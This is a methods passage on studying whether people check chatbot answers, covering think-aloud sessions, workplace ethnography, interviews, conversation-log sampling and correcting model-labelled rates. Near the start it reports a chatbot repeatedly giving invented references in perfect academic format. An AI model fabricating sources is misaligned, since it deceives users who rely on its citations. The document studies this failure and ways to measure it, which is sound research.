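Participants often started by asking the chatbot for sources. One, working in an area with little prior research, asked three times and got invented references in perfect academic format, with the same two links repeated. Opening the links didn't always help, since one person reached a missing page and another reached the wrong page. Searching for the reference in Google Scholar worked better, because a paper that doesn't exist doesn't turn up there.

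Checking a claim against a real paper took more work. One person copied "mind perception theory" from ChatGPT, searched for it in the paper and found nothing. They deleted "theory", searched again and found the passage. Others gave up on text search because the chatbot had reworded the claim or they couldn't remember its exact wording.

People learn nothing about an answer's accuracy from a dead link. If they search a source for a claim that it words differently, they might find no match and doubt or reject a correct answer. Coders therefore need to record whether the check left the person reassured, suspicious or unsure, and compare this with whether the answer was right, where that can be established.

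Some people consulted another AI. One felt reassured by the points two chatbots had in common. Another asked ChatGPT for a worked example of a formula but didn't trust its arithmetic, so they did the calculation in a programming tool. This was probably the soundest check in the study.

GPT-4o is an old model, and current chatbots that search the web probably invent fewer references. Problems with rewording are likely to last longer, because people want chatbots to put things in simpler words.

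The six people who put off checking were waiting until they wrote a paper or thesis, finalised the protocol for a literature review or built a dataset. Visani Scozzi and colleagues remark that the moment may never come. Following these checks properly could take months of workplace observation, but a simpler step would help. The researcher could save a screenshot of each unchecked answer, send it to the participant a month later and ask what happened to the answer.

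### Turning a passage into codes

One of the six, a PhD student in data visualisation, was summarising a paper with ChatGPT. The table applies the codes for verification and acting to four moments in the session.

| What the student said or did | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Said the summary had named the wrong AI model: "It was GPT-4v, not just GPT-4" | Relied on prior knowledge; contradicted the answer | They could name what they compared it with, a paper they had looked at before |
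| Added that "it kind of doesn't matter" | No acting code yet; note a known error left in place | Tolerating a mistake isn't using it. "Used" or "adapted" applies once they write something |
| Wanted to know what the summary meant by "prior research" and where the data came from | "Only intended", until the recording shows what they did | Saying "I need to know" isn't a check. If they then open the paper to test the summary, it becomes "opened the cited source" |
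| Put off further checking until they used the material | Only intended | It becomes "deferred" if they do it |

Two careful coders could disagree about the first row. The student may have deliberately compared the summary with their memory, or may have simply noticed the mistake, which would count as an error caught without a check. The transcript doesn't show which happened, but asking the student at the time ("How did you spot that?") could have settled it.

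The risk formula counts an error as harmless once the person has caught it, but the student in the second row caught an error and kept it. That was probably fine here. But the formula would also count the error as harmless if a patient noticed that the chatbot had confused two similar drugs and decided that they were "basically the same", which could be dangerous.

### Chat beside a search engine

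Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, assigned the tasks, so they knew the right answers. Their 22 participants, recruited mainly through a German university, thought aloud while answering four yes-or-no health questions, such as whether traction helps low back pain. The correct answers came from Cochrane reviews, which pool the clinical evidence on a treatment. The screen showed a search engine beside a chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5, now very outdated, and gave no sources.

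People did 26 of the 88 tasks with search alone, 17 with chat alone and 45 with both. They usually moved from search to chat because the results disappointed them, and from chat to search mostly to verify what the chatbot had told them. In the 17 chat-only tasks, the researchers found just one attempt at checking, by someone who asked the chatbot which studies supported its claim. One participant laughed that they couldn't verify the chatbot's answer and said they would trust it completely anyway.

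Confidence rose on all four questions, but accuracy didn't.

| Question | Right answer | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before and after (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? | No | 64% | 36% | 1.4 → 5.0 |
| Do sealants prevent decay in permanent teeth? | Yes | 77% | 100% | 3.8 → 6.0 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? | Yes | 55% | 95% | 2.8 → 5.4 |
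| Does traction help low back pain? | No | 59% | 14% | 2.1 → 5.5 |

Mayerhofer and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03) between using a verification tactic and ending up with the right answer. One possible explanation is that the sources people checked shared the chatbot's error. The two questions that people got wrong were the two where the correct answer was no. The reported percentages work out to 46 yes answers out of 88 before searching and 76 afterwards, so what people read seems to have persuaded them that treatments work. If the chatbot and most web pages about traction are both hopeful, comparing them would confirm the error.

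The correlation also mixes two questions that nearly everyone got right (43 of 44 answers) with two that most people got wrong (11 of 44 correct). People used both tools more often on the hard pair, and they checked most when they used both, so any benefit from checking would be hard to see. The most common tactic, used in 43 tasks, was judging information by where it came from. This is a weak check, and a stricter codebook would class it as choosing a source. I therefore read the 0.03 as little more than evidence that this kind of checking didn't help people get the two hard questions right.

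Five of the 22 participants never used a verification tactic, while two used them in every task. An experiment that gave people wrong answers also found that checking was largely a personal habit.

### What thinking aloud does to checking

*Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints* (Hertzum and Holmegaard, 2013) summarises the three levels of speaking while working that the psychologists Ericsson and Simon distinguished. At the first, people say words already in their heads. At the second, they put images or ideas into words. At the third, they give reasons or describe feelings, which they have to retrieve or make up on the spot, and this can change what they do next.

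Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Plain thinking aloud had no detectable effect on how well people did a task, though it tended to slow them down. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked in silence.

In a study of checking, better performance is a problem. When asked "Why did you accept that?", a person who accepted an answer because it sounded right may want a better reason, such as having opened the link. *Scrutinising usability evaluation*, by Hertzum, Hansen and Andersen, compared silence, plain thinking aloud and a relaxed version of the method. According to *Usability Testing*, people in the relaxed version took longer, scrolled more and moved between pages more often. An observer would record those extra page visits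 as checks. The experiment had only eight participants, according to MeasuringU, a site about usability research, and its tasks didn't involve AI. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues also asked questions during the task, so their participants may have checked more than they would have done alone.

There is also an error in the other direction, because people who get used to a task stop paying attention to the intermediate steps and can't report them. Visani Scozzi and colleagues concede that they couldn't see most quick decisions not to verify. Their seven factors therefore describe the decisions that people noticed themselves making, and habit probably matters more than the list suggests.

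Researchers can reduce the first error by asking only "what are you doing now?" during the task and saving "why" questions for the interview. They can also let people work in silence and then replay the recording with them. Makri and colleagues considered this, but it would not have fit in a one-hour session, and people may forget their reasons or invent new ones. Replaying only the minute after each answer appeared would be much quicker. A larger study could have half its participants work in silence and compare how many pages each half opened.

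### Walking through old conversations

Participants' old chats, like donated ones, are free of these effects. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed 27 people in the US and 26 in India who used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news. According to CNTI's *About This Study*, each hour-long interview began with general questions about news habits. Participants then shared their screens to show how they used a chatbot, and spent the last third of the interview going through past conversations.

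CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reports that people checked answers when the stakes were high or when an answer contradicted what they already assumed. The second trigger matches Visani Scozzi and colleagues' finding about prior knowledge, but in a much broader group. It also means that people are most likely to miss errors that agree with their assumptions.

People checked answers more when the stakes were higher. When immigration agents were active nearby, one person in the US went back and forth between ChatGPT, Gemini and law firms' pages to understand their rights. Some people in India used chatbots to understand visa requirements but confirmed the steps on official websites. For everyday questions, many took the presence of links as proof that an answer was accurate. One said there was no need to check, because "you can always double check if you want to".

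The most common check was to compare two chatbots. CNTI describes an Indian interviewee who wanted to know how long the chair of the US central bank would stay in office, because they were thinking about cryptocurrency. They asked three chatbots and pressed each for a yes or no. ChatGPT said yes, Google declined to give a one-word answer, and Perplexity first answered a slightly different question. The interviewee took Google's refusal as a sign of political bias. A coder could record this as "asked another AI", but the person seems to have been looking for a chatbot that would give a definite answer, rather than checking whether the first one was right.

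CNTI warns that its interviews show the range of what people do, not how often they do it. More than half of the interviewees said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot, but few could describe a particular case. Memory is the weak point of this method as well, because the chat preserves the question and the answer but not what the person did afterwards. People may also be unwilling to show the chats that matter most.

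As with critical-incident surveys, recent occasions are better than examples the person chooses. The interviewer could take the five most recent chats in which the person tried to find something out, let them skip any they prefer to keep private, and record how many they skipped. For each chat, the interviewer can ask the same questions as in a diary study and look for traces of what the person did, such as a sent email, a calendar entry for the doctor or a packet of tablets with two missing.

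## Workplace ethnography

In a workplace ethnography, a researcher spends months in one organisation, watching people do their ordinary work and talking to them about it. Hour-long observation sessions usually end before people do the checks they have put off, but an ethnographer has a fair chance of still being there when somebody uses an AI answer they got earlier.

At work, the person who checks an AI answer is often not the person who asked for it. In an invented example, a back-pain charity is updating its leaflet. A writer asks a chatbot for a paragraph on painkillers, and the draft says that a short course of ibuprofen is fine with blood pressure tablets, without mentioning water tablets. The writer improves the wording and sends it to an editor, who assumes that the writer has checked the medicine and cuts two sentences. The charity's pharmacist reads only the table of doses, as usual.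 The leaflet goes to 20,000 homes. The conversation log ends with the draft, and the writer would truthfully record in a diary that the paragraph was sent for checking, so neither would show that nobody checked the advice on ibuprofen.

The chance that an error survives checking depends on how people divide the work. Suppose three people read a passage, and each would catch 60% of its errors when working alone. If they catch errors independently, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of errors get through. But if each relies on the other two and catches only 20%, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% get through, more than the 40% that one careful reader working alone would miss. Only someone who observes all three at work can tell which case is closer to the truth.

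A researcher who spends months on site also learns who is held responsible for an error. The charity's policy may say that the pharmacist approves all medical content, but when a reader complains, the director may call the writer. One marketing writer in Lee and colleagues' survey relied on a team for checking, but the survey couldn't show whether the team ever checked anything.

### Getting in and watching

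A director or head of department usually has to let the researcher in, and often wants something in return, such as evidence that the AI licences were worth buying. The researcher and the employer should agree in writing on what the employer will get. A reasonable offer is one report on the organisation as a whole, which staff receive on the same day. Permission from management doesn't commit the staff, so each person has to agree separately. The researcher should ask them again after a few months, because by then they know what the researcher notices.

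Researchers would do well to ask at the start for access to the places where checking happens, such as review meetings and the comments in shared documents, because they won't see much of it from a desk in the corner.

Shadowing means following one person from task to task for half a day or more. The researcher should shadow the people who receive AI drafts as well as those who ask for them, and should include the days before deadlines, when people have the least time to check. Staff may check more often at first because they are being watched. If checks become rarer over the first month, the early notes probably show more checking than is normal.

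Field notes are the main data. The researcher jots down a few words at the time, writes them up the same evening, and separates what they saw, what they heard and what they suspect. For the leaflet, a note might read:

- **Saw:** 14.10, the writer pastes the paragraph into the leaflet, reads the first sentence aloud and changes "medication" to "tablets". Opens no links.
- **Heard:** "Dan will look at it."
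- **Suspect:** The writer thinks that Dan checks the medicine. Ask Dan.
- **Missed:** In a meeting from 15.00 to 16.00.

The last line matters because the writer could have opened the ibuprofen packet leaflet at 15.30.

### Following one document

The researcher should pick a document when someone types the prompt, not after something has gone wrong. Starting from known mistakes would show how errors get through, but not how often. They then save the prompt, the answer and every later version, mark the AI-drafted passage in each, and ask everyone who handled it what they thought the others had checked. For the leaflet, the result might look like this:

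| Person | What they did to the paragraph | What they believed |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Changed the wording and passed it on | The editor or the pharmacist would check the facts |
| Editor | Cut two sentences | The writer had checked the facts |
| Pharmacist | Nothing, after reading only the dose table | Anything new and medical would come with a note |
| Director | Approved the leaflet | The pharmacist had approved it |

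Nobody in the table was lazy, and each would have given a truthful interview.

Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, compared the consultation transcript, the AI scribe's draft note and the doctor's final note for 248 patients at a Melbourne hospital. Doctors added 18,140 words to 44,589 words of drafts and deleted only 2,274. About 83% of the 872 additions contained something already in the transcript, so the drafts' main fault was leaving things out. These changes should have produced 60,455 words, but the final notes had 54,140, so some text probably disappeared without the analysis recording a deletion.

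Such traces show corrections but not reading. At least half of the notes lost no words at all, and a doctor who deleted nothing may have read every line or none. The study's estimate of time saved assumes that doctors read each draft in full, at 238 words a minute. That reading accounts for 3.1 of the 10.3 hours that the AI-assisted notes supposedly took, and nobody watched it happen. (One author is also affiliated with the company that supplied the software.)

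The types of edits people make help distinguish checking an AI draft from polishing it. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* categorized edits to drafts from 200 encounters and found that clinicians changed facts such as test orders, symptoms and prescriptions much more often than terminology or style. This suggests that they were reading for content.

### Interviews, leaving and protecting staff

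Interviews work best late in the researcher's stay, with the documents at hand. "Who checked this sentence?" is a better question than "How does your team check AI output?", because people tend to answer the second by reciting the policy. The researcher should also interview whoever would have to apologise for a mistake.

Researchers should announce their leaving date and stop taking on new documents a few weeks before it, so that the ones they are following can reach their final use. They can follow up on the rest in a return visit. *From Fact Checking to Content Moderation Inside a Newsroom* (2026) describes a study of 35 fact-checkers and editors at a European institution, in which the researchers returned to the office three times over two years and became "not quite friends, but not strangers either". The fact-checkers wanted to tell their story but also to stay loyal to their contracts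 and colleagues, which is a good reason to let people reread what they said before it is published.

Changing names gives people little protection when a study covers a single site. The charity has one pharmacist, so everyone there will know who skipped the paragraph. The researcher can describe the gap in the process without giving the job title, or merge several similar cases into one. They should keep their notes off the employer's computers and store the list of real names separately, because a court or regulator might be able to demand the notes. In *Beyond the Summary*, a study of an American television newsroom, the researchers did not release their field notes and interviews because readers could have identified the staff.

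### What workers say about checking

Most recent research on chatbots at work consists of interviews. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft researchers interviewed 27 people from 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023. Some participants showed their prompts and outputs, but the researchers relied on what people told them and didn't watch them work.

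The interviewees said that making a draft safe to send to a client, which the researchers call release work, usually took more effort than writing it. A sales lead described getting error pages from the chatbot's source links, then redoing the research to be able to defend claims that seemed right. A trainer in the power sector warned that outside your own expertise "you cannot review it, you cannot check". In a Kenyan law firm, a librarian checked legislation against the official Gazette and the government printers' records, and lawyers were supposed to use AI only as a starting point.

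A partner described the law firm's routine, which sounds like a good one, in a group interview with seven people, including an intern and two trainees. An intern who had skipped the librarian would be unlikely to say so in front of the partner. A researcher who spent a month in the firm's library would see how many AI drafts actually arrived there.

*If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) is also based only on interviews, in which 19 office workers described how they learned to use AI. Colleagues' tips helped, but people also took pride in removing every sign of AI from their work and saw this as proof of professional skill. Hiding their AI use gave them fewer chances to learn from one another. It probably weakens checking too, since an editor who doesn't know that a chatbot wrote a paragraph has less reason to look for invented facts.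 The sample left out workplaces that ban AI, where people presumably hide it most.

In *Context Collapse*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026) studied why AI tools disappoint professionals, using interviews and a little observation. All 15 interviewees, including a pharmacist, a radiologist and an accountant, either showed past work on screen or demonstrated how they would prompt. The tools didn't take enough account of people's projects, clients and requirements, so people had to do extra work to get what they needed. But a demonstration for a researcher shows how someone can work when the usual deadline and client are absent.

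### Accounts and conduct

*The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analyzes an unusually large set of 1,250 interviews, each 10 to 15 minutes long, in which an Anthropic chatbot asked people about AI at work. Another AI model coded what people hid and what they defended. One category, provenance, is about whether a worker can stand behind a document, and includes checking citations. It came up in 45.1% of the interviews and in 75.2% of those with scientists. Human coders agreed least with the model on this category (kappa of 0.24 and 0.26) and applied it more readily, so the true shares may be higher.

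Van Nuenen and colleagues say themselves that these are accounts and not observed behaviour. Some of their examples show what is missing:

| What a worker said | What someone on site could find out |
|---|---|
| A technical writer asks the AI for the first body sentence of each source it cites, and says this has always worked | Whether the writer compares the sentence with the real source. Otherwise the writer is only asking the same AI again |
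| A project lead reviews AI meeting notes, which sometimes leave out who agreed to do what | Which missing tasks the lead notices, and which nobody does |
| A business owner believes that a graphic designer just pastes instructions into an AI | What the designer does |

Accounts have one clear advantage over observation: people admit to a stranger things they would never do while being watched. A software developer told the chatbot about finishing a task in 16 minutes, letting the employer think it had taken the day, and enjoying a long weekend. Developers there shared their AI methods with one another and hid them from management. They are likely to associate an ethnographer introduced by management with management, and the ethnographer may need to sit with them for weeks before they show anything. Some may never do so, and a confidential interview away from the office is then the better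 method.

Nearly everyone says they check AI output. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, which analysed clinicians' online discussions, quotes one as writing, "I still review every note". Lawyers in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) described reviewing and revising AI drafts by hand. CIPD, a British professional body for human resources, reports on a law firm with a strict rule that a human must check every AI output. The clinician and the lawyers may well be describing their own work accurately, and the firm's rule may work. But the rule is evidence of what the firm wants, not of what its staff do, and "review" can mean anything from an hour with the statute book to a quick scroll.

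### What researchers have seen

The best-known recent fieldwork is a study by Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, at an American technology company of about 200 people. Ye told Laura Counts of the university's business school that the study involved more than 40 interviews and eight months of regular visits to observe people at work, attend meetings and join everyday conversations. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect*, reports that the interviews covered engineering, product, design, research and operations, and that the company didn't force anyone to use AI.

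AI increased the amount of work people did. They took on tasks that used to belong to someone else or that nobody would have tried. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also kept several jobs going at once, with AI running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings. One worker had expected to save time but found that "you just work the same amount or even more". The study had no comparison company without AI, so it can't show how much of the increase came from AI and how much from other causes, such as a busy year. Its description of how the extra work built up is convincing because Ye observed it in person.

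The study is about workload, and its findings don't show whether people checked less. Ye's warning that constant switching can impair judgement and increase errors over time is reasonable, but it isn't a count of errors. Somebody with four AI jobs running might skim all four, or use the time they save to review each one properly. People who take on a colleague's kind of work probably have more trouble spotting mistakes in it, as the Kenyan and Nigerian interviews suggest. To test that, a researcher at such a company would have to follow some of the outputs.

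*Beyond the Summary* (2026) comes closer to studying how people check AI output. Its researchers observed staff at a local television station in the American Midwest who were starting to use an AI editorial tool. Staff caught output that read well but was wrong about their own area, and corrected it before it aired. The finished story showed no sign of the correction. The findings are provisional, come from a first round of observation, and include no counts. The paper also argues that local newsrooms do valuable work that chatbots leave out, which gave the researchers a reason to notice the errors staff caught. Errors that staff missed are much harder to observe, because an observer who doesn't know the town will also miss a wrong street name. A study like this therefore needs a local expert to assess the accuracy of what aired.

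*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes 14 weeks that researchers spent with student journalists who were making news videos with AI, giving them the support an editor would provide. This role brought the researchers close to the work, but it also meant that the students' checking depended partly on the researchers.

For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) placed observers in the room for 169 consultations at a Singapore hospital. With an AI scribe, doctors spent 4.5 minutes on documentation per patient, down from 5.3. The observers timed reviewing, editing, copying and waiting for the draft as one block, so the study doesn't show how long doctors spent reading the AI's notes. Doctors also had to finish each note during or straight after the consultation, so they couldn't leave checking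 until later. Having observers in the room still helps, because hospital software typically records how long a note is open, which can include time when the doctor is doing something else.

Nobody seems to have published an observational study of lawyers checking chatbot output. Makri and colleagues' sessions with London lawyers show that such observation is possible, though confidentiality makes it harder for researchers to stay for months.

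### Radiologists and unexplained answers

Workplace fieldwork on chatbots is still rare, but *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes fieldwork of this kind on earlier AI tools. Radiologists in three departments of a major American hospital used the tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer or estimate the age of a child's bones. The tools gave a result without the reasoning behind it.

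In all three departments, the AI's results often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and made them less certain. Radiologists in one department regularly took the AI's results into account in their final diagnoses. They had developed ways of working out how the AI's finding related to their own, which the researchers call interrogation practices. Radiologists in the other two departments didn't do this, and didn't incorporate the AI's results into their final decisions.

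An expert who sees a conflicting answer learns that somebody is wrong but not who, so the conflict alone doesn't amount to a check. An expert who can't investigate will probably keep their first opinion. An interview would have missed much of this, since radiologists in every department could truthfully say that they looked at the AI's result and made up their own mind.

Ignoring a tool is safe only if the tool is worse than the person. Knowable Magazine now describes AI in radiology as matching or exceeding physicians' performance, so ignoring it today could lead to more underreliance, where experts reject right answers. Unlike those older tools, chatbots give reasons when asked. This makes it easier to start questioning an answer, but the reasons come from the same system as the answer, so the expert still needs something independent to compare them with.

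### From one workplace to others

A study of one site can show that something happens and how, but not how common it is. *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (2026), based on ten interviews in one local newsroom, aims for transferability by describing the newsroom in enough detail for readers to judge whether their own workplace is similar. This is a reasonable aim, but readers may not know which details matter.

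Researchers can also choose a site because findings there would support broader conclusions. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) used interviews over ten months to study Norwegian newsrooms during the 2025 election, because journalists should be especially careful with AI at such a time. If checks lapse there, they probably lapse in quieter months too, but careful checking during an election is weak evidence of careful checking at other times.

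A second site is a stronger test if it differs in the suspected cause. Suppose the researcher at the charity concludes that writers skip checks because a pharmacist checks after them. The next site should be an organisation with similar leaflets and no pharmacist. If writers there check just as little, the explanation is doubtful. If they check more, it gains some support, although the two organisations will also differ in other ways. The radiology study made this kind of comparison by covering three departments, only one of which used its AI results. A researcher who visited only that department would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one who visited either of the others.

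Logs can provide larger samples than fieldwork. Suppose the researcher followed 40 AI-drafted passages by six writers and saw no check before handover for 30 of them, or 75%. If passages by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, as assumed in the diary calculation, the 40 passages carry about as much information as 15 independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 50% to 90%. Several hundred passages from other teams' chat logs and document histories would give a far more precise estimate. These records might show a consultant arguing with a chatbot, but they would miss checks that leave no trace in them, such as a phone call to the client.

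The fieldwork can help correct for this. If four of the ten checks the researcher saw also left a trace in the logs, the logs record about 40% of checks. Traces of checking in 6% of logged passages would then suggest a true rate of about 15%. That correction rests on only ten checks in one building, so the researcher should repeat it at the second site before applying it to anyone else.

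## Analysing chatbot conversation logs

Conversation logs store the text and times of people's exchanges with a chatbot. They give researchers far more cases than fieldwork does, but they cover only what happens inside the chat.

### Where logs come from

The companies that run chatbots hold by far the most logs, and outsiders normally see only what the companies choose to publish. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, who objects that no independent source can corroborate those reports. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which pooled 24,521 conversations, collected with users' consent, from seven earlier datasets.

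In spring 2026 Anthropic tried a more open arrangement for studying logs of its chatbot, Claude. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how three outside groups wrote their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations each. Claude answered the questions for every conversation, and the researchers saw only categories and totals, not the conversations themselves. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 conversations in this way.

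The largest public collection of chatbot conversations is WildChat, whose makers gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to have their chats collected. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) used the extended version, which runs from April 2023 to July 2025 and has over 4.7 million conversations.

In data donation, people give researchers a copy of their own personal data. European data protection law (the GDPR) gives them the right to get that copy from the company that holds it. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 ChatGPT users through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and paid them $5 each for their conversations. Their dataset, InVivoGPT, has 138,231 conversations going back to December 2022, with 825,672 turns (each a message and its reply).

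| Source | Example | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | Shao and colleagues' sample | Users of other companies' chatbots, and customers on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans |
| Public collections | WildChat | People who didn't want strangers to read their chats, and people content with the chatbot they already had |
| Data donation | InVivoGPT | People with fewer than 100 conversations or 90 days of use, and anyone who wouldn't hand over their history. Only four donors were 65 or older |

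Most employees whose firm pays for Claude would be missing from the Stanford sample, and someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine twice a year would be missing from InVivoGPT. That infrequent user may well be worse at spotting a bad answer than a daily user. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on three public collections, including WildChat, but warns that none is a random sample of AI use and doesn't use them to estimate how many people discuss politics.

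People who used WildChat also knew researchers would get their chats, whereas donors wrote most of theirs before hearing of the study. But donors can probably delete embarrassing chats before requesting a copy of their chats to donate.

About 95% of WildChat's users had a single conversation, and Karnam and colleagues found only 837 who met their entry rule of 100 conversations and 90 days. They compared 300 of these users with the 300 donors. The donors' conversations averaged 6.0 turns and 16.6 hours, against 2.6 turns and 0.4 hours for the WildChat users. The donors' average duration is high because some people return to the same chat for weeks, so a logged conversation can contain many sessions and several episodes.

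*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) splits long chat histories into units wherever the wording of consecutive messages stops overlapping. Its data come from 2,626 paid volunteers in the US, who sent more than 1.1 million messages to ChatGPT and Gemini. The rule takes little computation, but it would separate "Is ibuprofen safe with blood pressure tablets?" from "Would paracetamol be better?" because they share no words, even though they belong to the same episode. The rule leaves chats of ten or fewer messages whole, so it would avoid this mistake in most short exchanges. It would also keep an unrelated question about train times in the same unit as the ibuprofen question.

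### Sampling people, then conversations

The obvious way to sample a log is to draw conversations at random, but this over-represents heavy users. InVivoGPT's donors had 461 conversations each on average, with a standard deviation of 531. The owner of a randomly drawn conversation has, on average:

(461² + 531²) / 461 ≈ 1,070 conversations

That is more than twice the average donor's number. If heavy users check less because they trust the chatbot more, a random sample of conversations will make the average user look less careful than they are.

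A better procedure is to sample people first, then draw the same number of conversations from each and record how many each person had in total. Researchers can then work out both the pooled rate across all conversations and the average across people.

This also saves work, because with the correlation of 0.3 from the diary calculation, 20 conversations from each of 300 people give about as much information as 900 independent ones, and adding more conversations per person could never raise that figure above 1,000.

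Sampling by person is harder with WildChat, which identifies people only by technical traces such as a scrambled IP address. Somebody who chats at home and on the train may count as two users, and everyone in an office may count as one. With provider logs, the company has to do the sampling. Shao and colleagues received a random sample of conversations, so their percentages are shares of conversations, not of people.

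The next step is to separate information-seeking conversations from the rest. A person who asks for a limerick has nothing to verify, so counting such requests makes checking look rarer than it is. Researchers also have to decide which other conversations to exclude. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat and excluded immediate refusals, explicit material and attempts to break the model's safety rules before sampling 100,000. A study of checking should probably make similar exclusions and report how many conversations each one removes.

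### Labelling with a language model

Researchers can't practically read 100,000 conversations, so they write a definition, such as "the user asks the chatbot to confirm or defend a factual claim", and have a language model apply it to each one. The model will make mistakes, so people need to label a sample by hand, without seeing the model's labels, and compare the results.

Karnam and colleagues did this for 50 conversations containing 262 turns. Two of them labelled each item and a third settled disagreements. GPT-4o's labelling accuracy ranged from 70% for topics to 83% for humanlike language in ChatGPT's replies. The people agreed with each other noticeably more than the model agreed with them. Their average kappa was 0.84, which already subtracts agreement by chance, while the model's average accuracy was 77% without that correction. Karnam and colleagues treat the two figures as close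 and suggest that people found the labelling almost as hard as the model did.

Shao and colleagues tested each of their definitions on ten WildChat conversations. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with the human labels 56% of the time at first, and they reworded the definitions until agreement reached 100%. Even on fresh conversations, ten correct labels out of ten would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 70%. The true accuracy could be lower still because they used the same ten conversations to revise the wording.

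Outside researchers also could not test the definitions on Claude conversations, because they are not allowed to read them. Anthropic reports that some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's logs, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

Anthropic's appendix to that report (2026) describes another problem. A model that has to give an answer for every conversation will give one even when the conversation contains no evidence for it. If researchers ask what went wrong in each chat and don't allow "nothing" as an answer, the model will name a problem in all of them. A definition of checking also needs to allow for "none", or the model may label an ordinary follow-up question as an expression of doubt.

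### Correcting the rate

Once people have labelled a sample, researchers can correct the model's count. Two figures describe its mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real checks that the model labels as checks. Specificity is the share of non-checks that it correctly leaves alone. The observed rate mixes real checks that the model caught with false alarms:

observed = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

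Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the model labels 12% of answers as checked, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%:

true rate = (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 9.3%

Per 1,000 answers, the numbers look like this:

| | Model's label: check | Model's label: no check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real check | 75 | 18 | 93 |
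| No check | 45 | 862 | 907 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The model correctly labelled 95% of the unchecked answers, but more than a third of the answers it labelled as checked had not been checked. Unchecked answers are so common that even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

Estimating specificity therefore requires a large hand-labelled sample. If people label 100 answers as unchecked and the model classifies 95 of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from about 89% to 98%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from 1% to 13%, a range too wide to be much use. With 950 correct out of 1,000, the range narrows to between 7% and 11%. An error in the sensitivity matters less here, since a value of 70% instead of 80% would only raise the corrected rate from 9.3% to 10.8%.

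The correction also assumes that the model makes mistakes at the same rate in the full log as in the hand-labelled sample. If the sample is in English and a third of the log is in German, that assumption is untested for the German conversations. Researchers who compare two groups, such as free and paying users, should label a sample from each, because a model that misses more checks in one group can make the groups appear to differ when they don't.

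### What people ask

*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt so far to find the information-seeking messages in the public logs. The team labelled 3,077 information-seeking questions by hand, trained three small language models on them, and applied the models to more than 1.8 million messages from four collections. On average, 40% of the messages were information-seeking. Of these, 37% were in risk-sensitive domains such as health, money and law, and 60% were analytical, meaning they called for comparison, judgement or advice instead of a single fact.

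By those figures, about 15% of all messages were questions in a risk-sensitive domain. But the 40% depends heavily on whose messages the researchers studied. Information seeking made up 42% of messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website for comparing chatbots, and 74% in a survey whose participants donated up to ten prompts each. In WildChat, 56% of messages asked the chatbot to write or transform text. Most people don't take everyday health questions to either the website or WildChat, and survey participants may pick prompts that make them look curious. The true share among ordinary users could be anywhere between these figures.

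The domains are also broad. Health made up 9.1% of information-seeking questions, and its examples include both "Foods high in protein" and "If I am allergic to azithromycin, can I take amoxicillin?" A wrong answer to the second could put someone in hospital. The 37% is therefore an upper limit on the share of questions with serious stakes within these domains, and a researcher who wants to estimate the severity term would have to relabel the questions.

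The distinction between factual and analytical questions is more useful for studying how people check answers. A person can settle a factual question by looking in one good source, but no single source can settle whether to change jobs. People asked relatively more factual questions about health, law and politics than about money or relationships, so some of the riskiest questions may also be among the easiest to check.

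Ceron and colleagues then asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 questions from the dataset, with and without web search. An automated fact-checker scored their answers to factual questions on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.890 | 0.896 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.867 | 0.916 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.878 | 0.852 |

Only Gemini's improvement was statistically significant. The paper cites research finding that people trust answers more when the chatbot has searched the web, so if search doesn't also make answers more accurate, more errors will go unnoticed. However, the fact-checker used a language model with Google Search, so small differences between the scores may not mean much.

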